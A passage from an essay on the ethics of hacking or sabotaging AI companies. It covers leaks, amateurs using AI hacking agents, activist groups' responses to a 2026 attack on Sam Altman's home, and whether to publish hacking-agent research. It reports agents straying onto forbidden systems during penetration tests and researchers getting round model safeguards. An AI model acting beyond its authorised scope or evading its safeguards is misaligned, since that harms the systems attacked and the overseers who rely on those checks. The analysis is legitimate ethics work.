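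Sabotage might delay a company, but probably not for long if it has backups, money and skilled staff, and its competitors would carry on. The company might also become more secretive in response, which would make it harder for outsiders to check its safety. A hacker who wanted to slow AI development as a whole would have to explain why weakening one company would do that, and why the delay would last once the company had repaired the damage.

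A leak that exposed a hidden danger would have a better chance of doing good, because publicity could lead a government or the company to act. Delmas says that leaking government secrets can be justified if it reveals serious wrongdoing or policies the public should know about, and if the leaker takes care to limit the harm and first tries lawful ways of publicising the information. These conditions seem reasonable for companies too. An employee who has seen evidence of a danger is much more likely to meet them than a stranger who breaks in hoping to find some. The stranger can't know whether the intrusion is justified until it is over, and most people who search a company's files on a hunch will find only ordinary business.

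### An amateur's judgement

All these judgements are harder for amateurs. Happe and colleagues describe a "capability-ethics gap" in which people who get hacking skills from AI miss the ethical training, as Schneier argues, and also lack the technical knowledge to check the AI's output. They argue that the user remains responsible for what an agent foreseeably does.

An amateur who can't read an agent's code or tell which systems it is attacking can't estimate the harm it will do, so they can't honestly claim that the harm will be smaller than the benefit. Bellaby doesn't expect hackers to predict every consequence, and an amateur might not foresee that an agent would damage a hospital's records. But they do know that they can't read its code or tell what it is attacking. Most of the professionals who used an agent in the penetration-testing trial strayed onto forbidden systems, so an amateur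 should expect to do the same.

The number of conditions makes overconfidence especially dangerous. Suppose a hacker is 70% sure that each of the four premises is true, and treats them as independent. The chance that all four are true is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24, or 24%.

The hacker would feel fairly confident at every step and still probably be wrong. Some people would accept a 24% chance of being right if the alternative might be human extinction. But they would also have to consider the chance that the attack makes extinction more likely, for instance by spreading a dangerous model.

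### Secrecy and accountability

A protester who accepts arrest gives the public a chance to judge the act and shows that they aren't in it for personal gain, while a hacker who hides does neither. Some philosophers think hacktivists can show respect for the law in other ways. Bellaby suggests that, before acting, anonymous hackers should publish their aims and let other people object. He thinks this would reduce bias, though it wouldn't guarantee a good decision.

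His proposal poorly suits a serious attack on an AI company, because publishing the plan would warn the company and the police. It suits a lone amateur even less. A group that needs ten skilled members for an attack has to persuade all of them, and any of them may raise doubts. An amateur with an AI agent may not need anyone's agreement. If the agent refuses, the amateur can look for one that won't.

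### What campaigners say about illegal action

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested a suspect, a 20-year-old man according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). The attack brought new scrutiny to groups that oppose AI development.

The groups condemned the attack at once. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) rejects all violence, intimidation and harassment. The suspect had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and had attended none of its events, according to The Verge. The head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).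 The blogger thezvi argued in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence would be immoral even if it worked, and that nothing hurts a cause more.

These statements respond to an attack on a person's home, which is much worse than copying a company's files, so they don't necessarily show what the groups think about hacking. Their rules on breaking the law are more relevant. *You can't trust violence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that PauseAI rejects all illegal activity, which would rule out hacking. Stop AI is willing to break the law but defines violence to include property damage. Deleting a company's data would probably count as damage, but copying it might not.

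Stop AI's approach also differs from a secret intrusion. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that police arrested three Stop AI protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. The group wanted to argue in court that the blockades were necessary to prevent imminent harm, a defence that is unlikely to succeed in California. This approach is much closer to Himma's idea of civil disobedience than hacking is, though the blockades still inconvenience people who work there.

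Quieter forms of sabotage are controversial too. When someone suggested online that OpenAI employees who objected to the company should stay in their jobs and work badly, some readers replied that this was dishonest and that such employees should resign. Others thought it was acceptable to do only the minimum, but not to actively damage the company's work.

The groups have practical reasons to worry about what others do in their name. PauseAI complained that commentators had used the attack on Altman's home to portray the whole AI safety movement as dangerous or extremist. A serious hack could have the same effect, and companies could use it to justify telling outsiders less. Nobody has measured how much such attacks change public opinion, so thezvi's claim that nothing hurts a cause more is a judgement. PauseAI also argues that peaceful groups make attacks less likely, because without them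 frightened people would be left to act alone. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* says the group wants to give people's concerns a peaceful outlet.

### Should researchers publish attack tools?

Researchers who build hacking agents don't attack anyone without permission, but their work can help people who do, because attackers can download the same tools. The researchers still have good reasons to publish. Defenders need to know what agents can do, other scientists need to check the results, and cheap automated testing could help organisations that can't afford a professional.

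Coordinated disclosure doesn't solve this problem. Someone who writes an exploit for one flaw can warn the software's maker and wait for a fix before publishing it. Happe and colleagues point out that an agent isn't built for any particular flaw, so there is no single company to warn and no fix to wait for. They compare building an agent to teaching students how to hack.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examines how researchers deal with the problem. The revised version covers 54 studies from 2023 to 2026 that introduced hacking agents.

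| What the study reported | Share of the 54 studies |
|---|---|
| Protecting the test environment from accidents | 91% |
| Recognising that others could misuse the work | 57% |
| Releasing the source code | 39% |
| Giving defenders any advice | 31% |
| Getting round a model's safeguards | 17% |
| Taking a concrete step against misuse | 15% |
| Telling the model's provider how they got round its safeguards | 0% |

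Of the 31 studies that recognised the risk of misuse, 24 (77%) reported no concrete step against it. Studies that released their code or prompts were more likely to mention misuse than those that didn't (70% compared with 44%), so discussing the danger evidently didn't stop researchers from releasing this material.

The audit counts only what researchers wrote, so it may miss precautions they took but didn't mention. Happe and Cito therefore tried a very generous count, which treated general security advice and every unexplained decision not to release code as precautions. This raised the share of studies with some protection against misuse to 70%. They also acknowledge that getting round safeguards goes back to the field's two earliest papers, one of which they wrote themselves.

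Six major security conferences have ethics requirements for 2026 and can reject papers that don't meet them. Of these, only USENIX Security requires every paper to describe how its authors have reduced the possible harms or to list the harms that remain. Happe and Cito expect many researchers to satisfy the new rules by describing dangers without doing anything about them. They recommend that papers include advice for defenders, and that researchers tell AI providers how they bypassed a model's safeguards, as they would tell a software company about a flaw.

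They also want researchers to consider what their tools will do with future models. Only two of the 54 studies said that better models would make misuse of their agent more dangerous. An agent that can barely attack a practice network today may become far more capable when someone connects it to next year's model, even if its code stays the same. Happe and colleagues argue that it would be unfair to blame a tool's developer for abilities that nobody could have foreseen. That excuse is much weaker now than it was in 2023, because anyone building an agent knows that models keep improving, even if they can't predict what the next one will do.

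Broad legal restrictions have their own drawbacks. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms exports, added controls on intrusion software. Researchers and companies protested that the rules would obstruct ordinary work such as sharing information about vulnerabilities across borders. The United States declined to implement the controls as written, and the members later narrowed them.

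Researchers can often publish their findings without making their code public. They can report which kinds of system an agent broke into, how often it succeeded and what stopped it, and give the code only to people who need to check the result. The code deserves more caution than the findings because people can keep sharing it after attackers begin to use it, as they did with Artex. Someone has to decide who may have the code, however, and could unfairly refuse a tester without a well-known employer. Clear criteria and an appeals process would reduce that unfairness, and researchers can reverse a decision to withhold code, unlike a public release.
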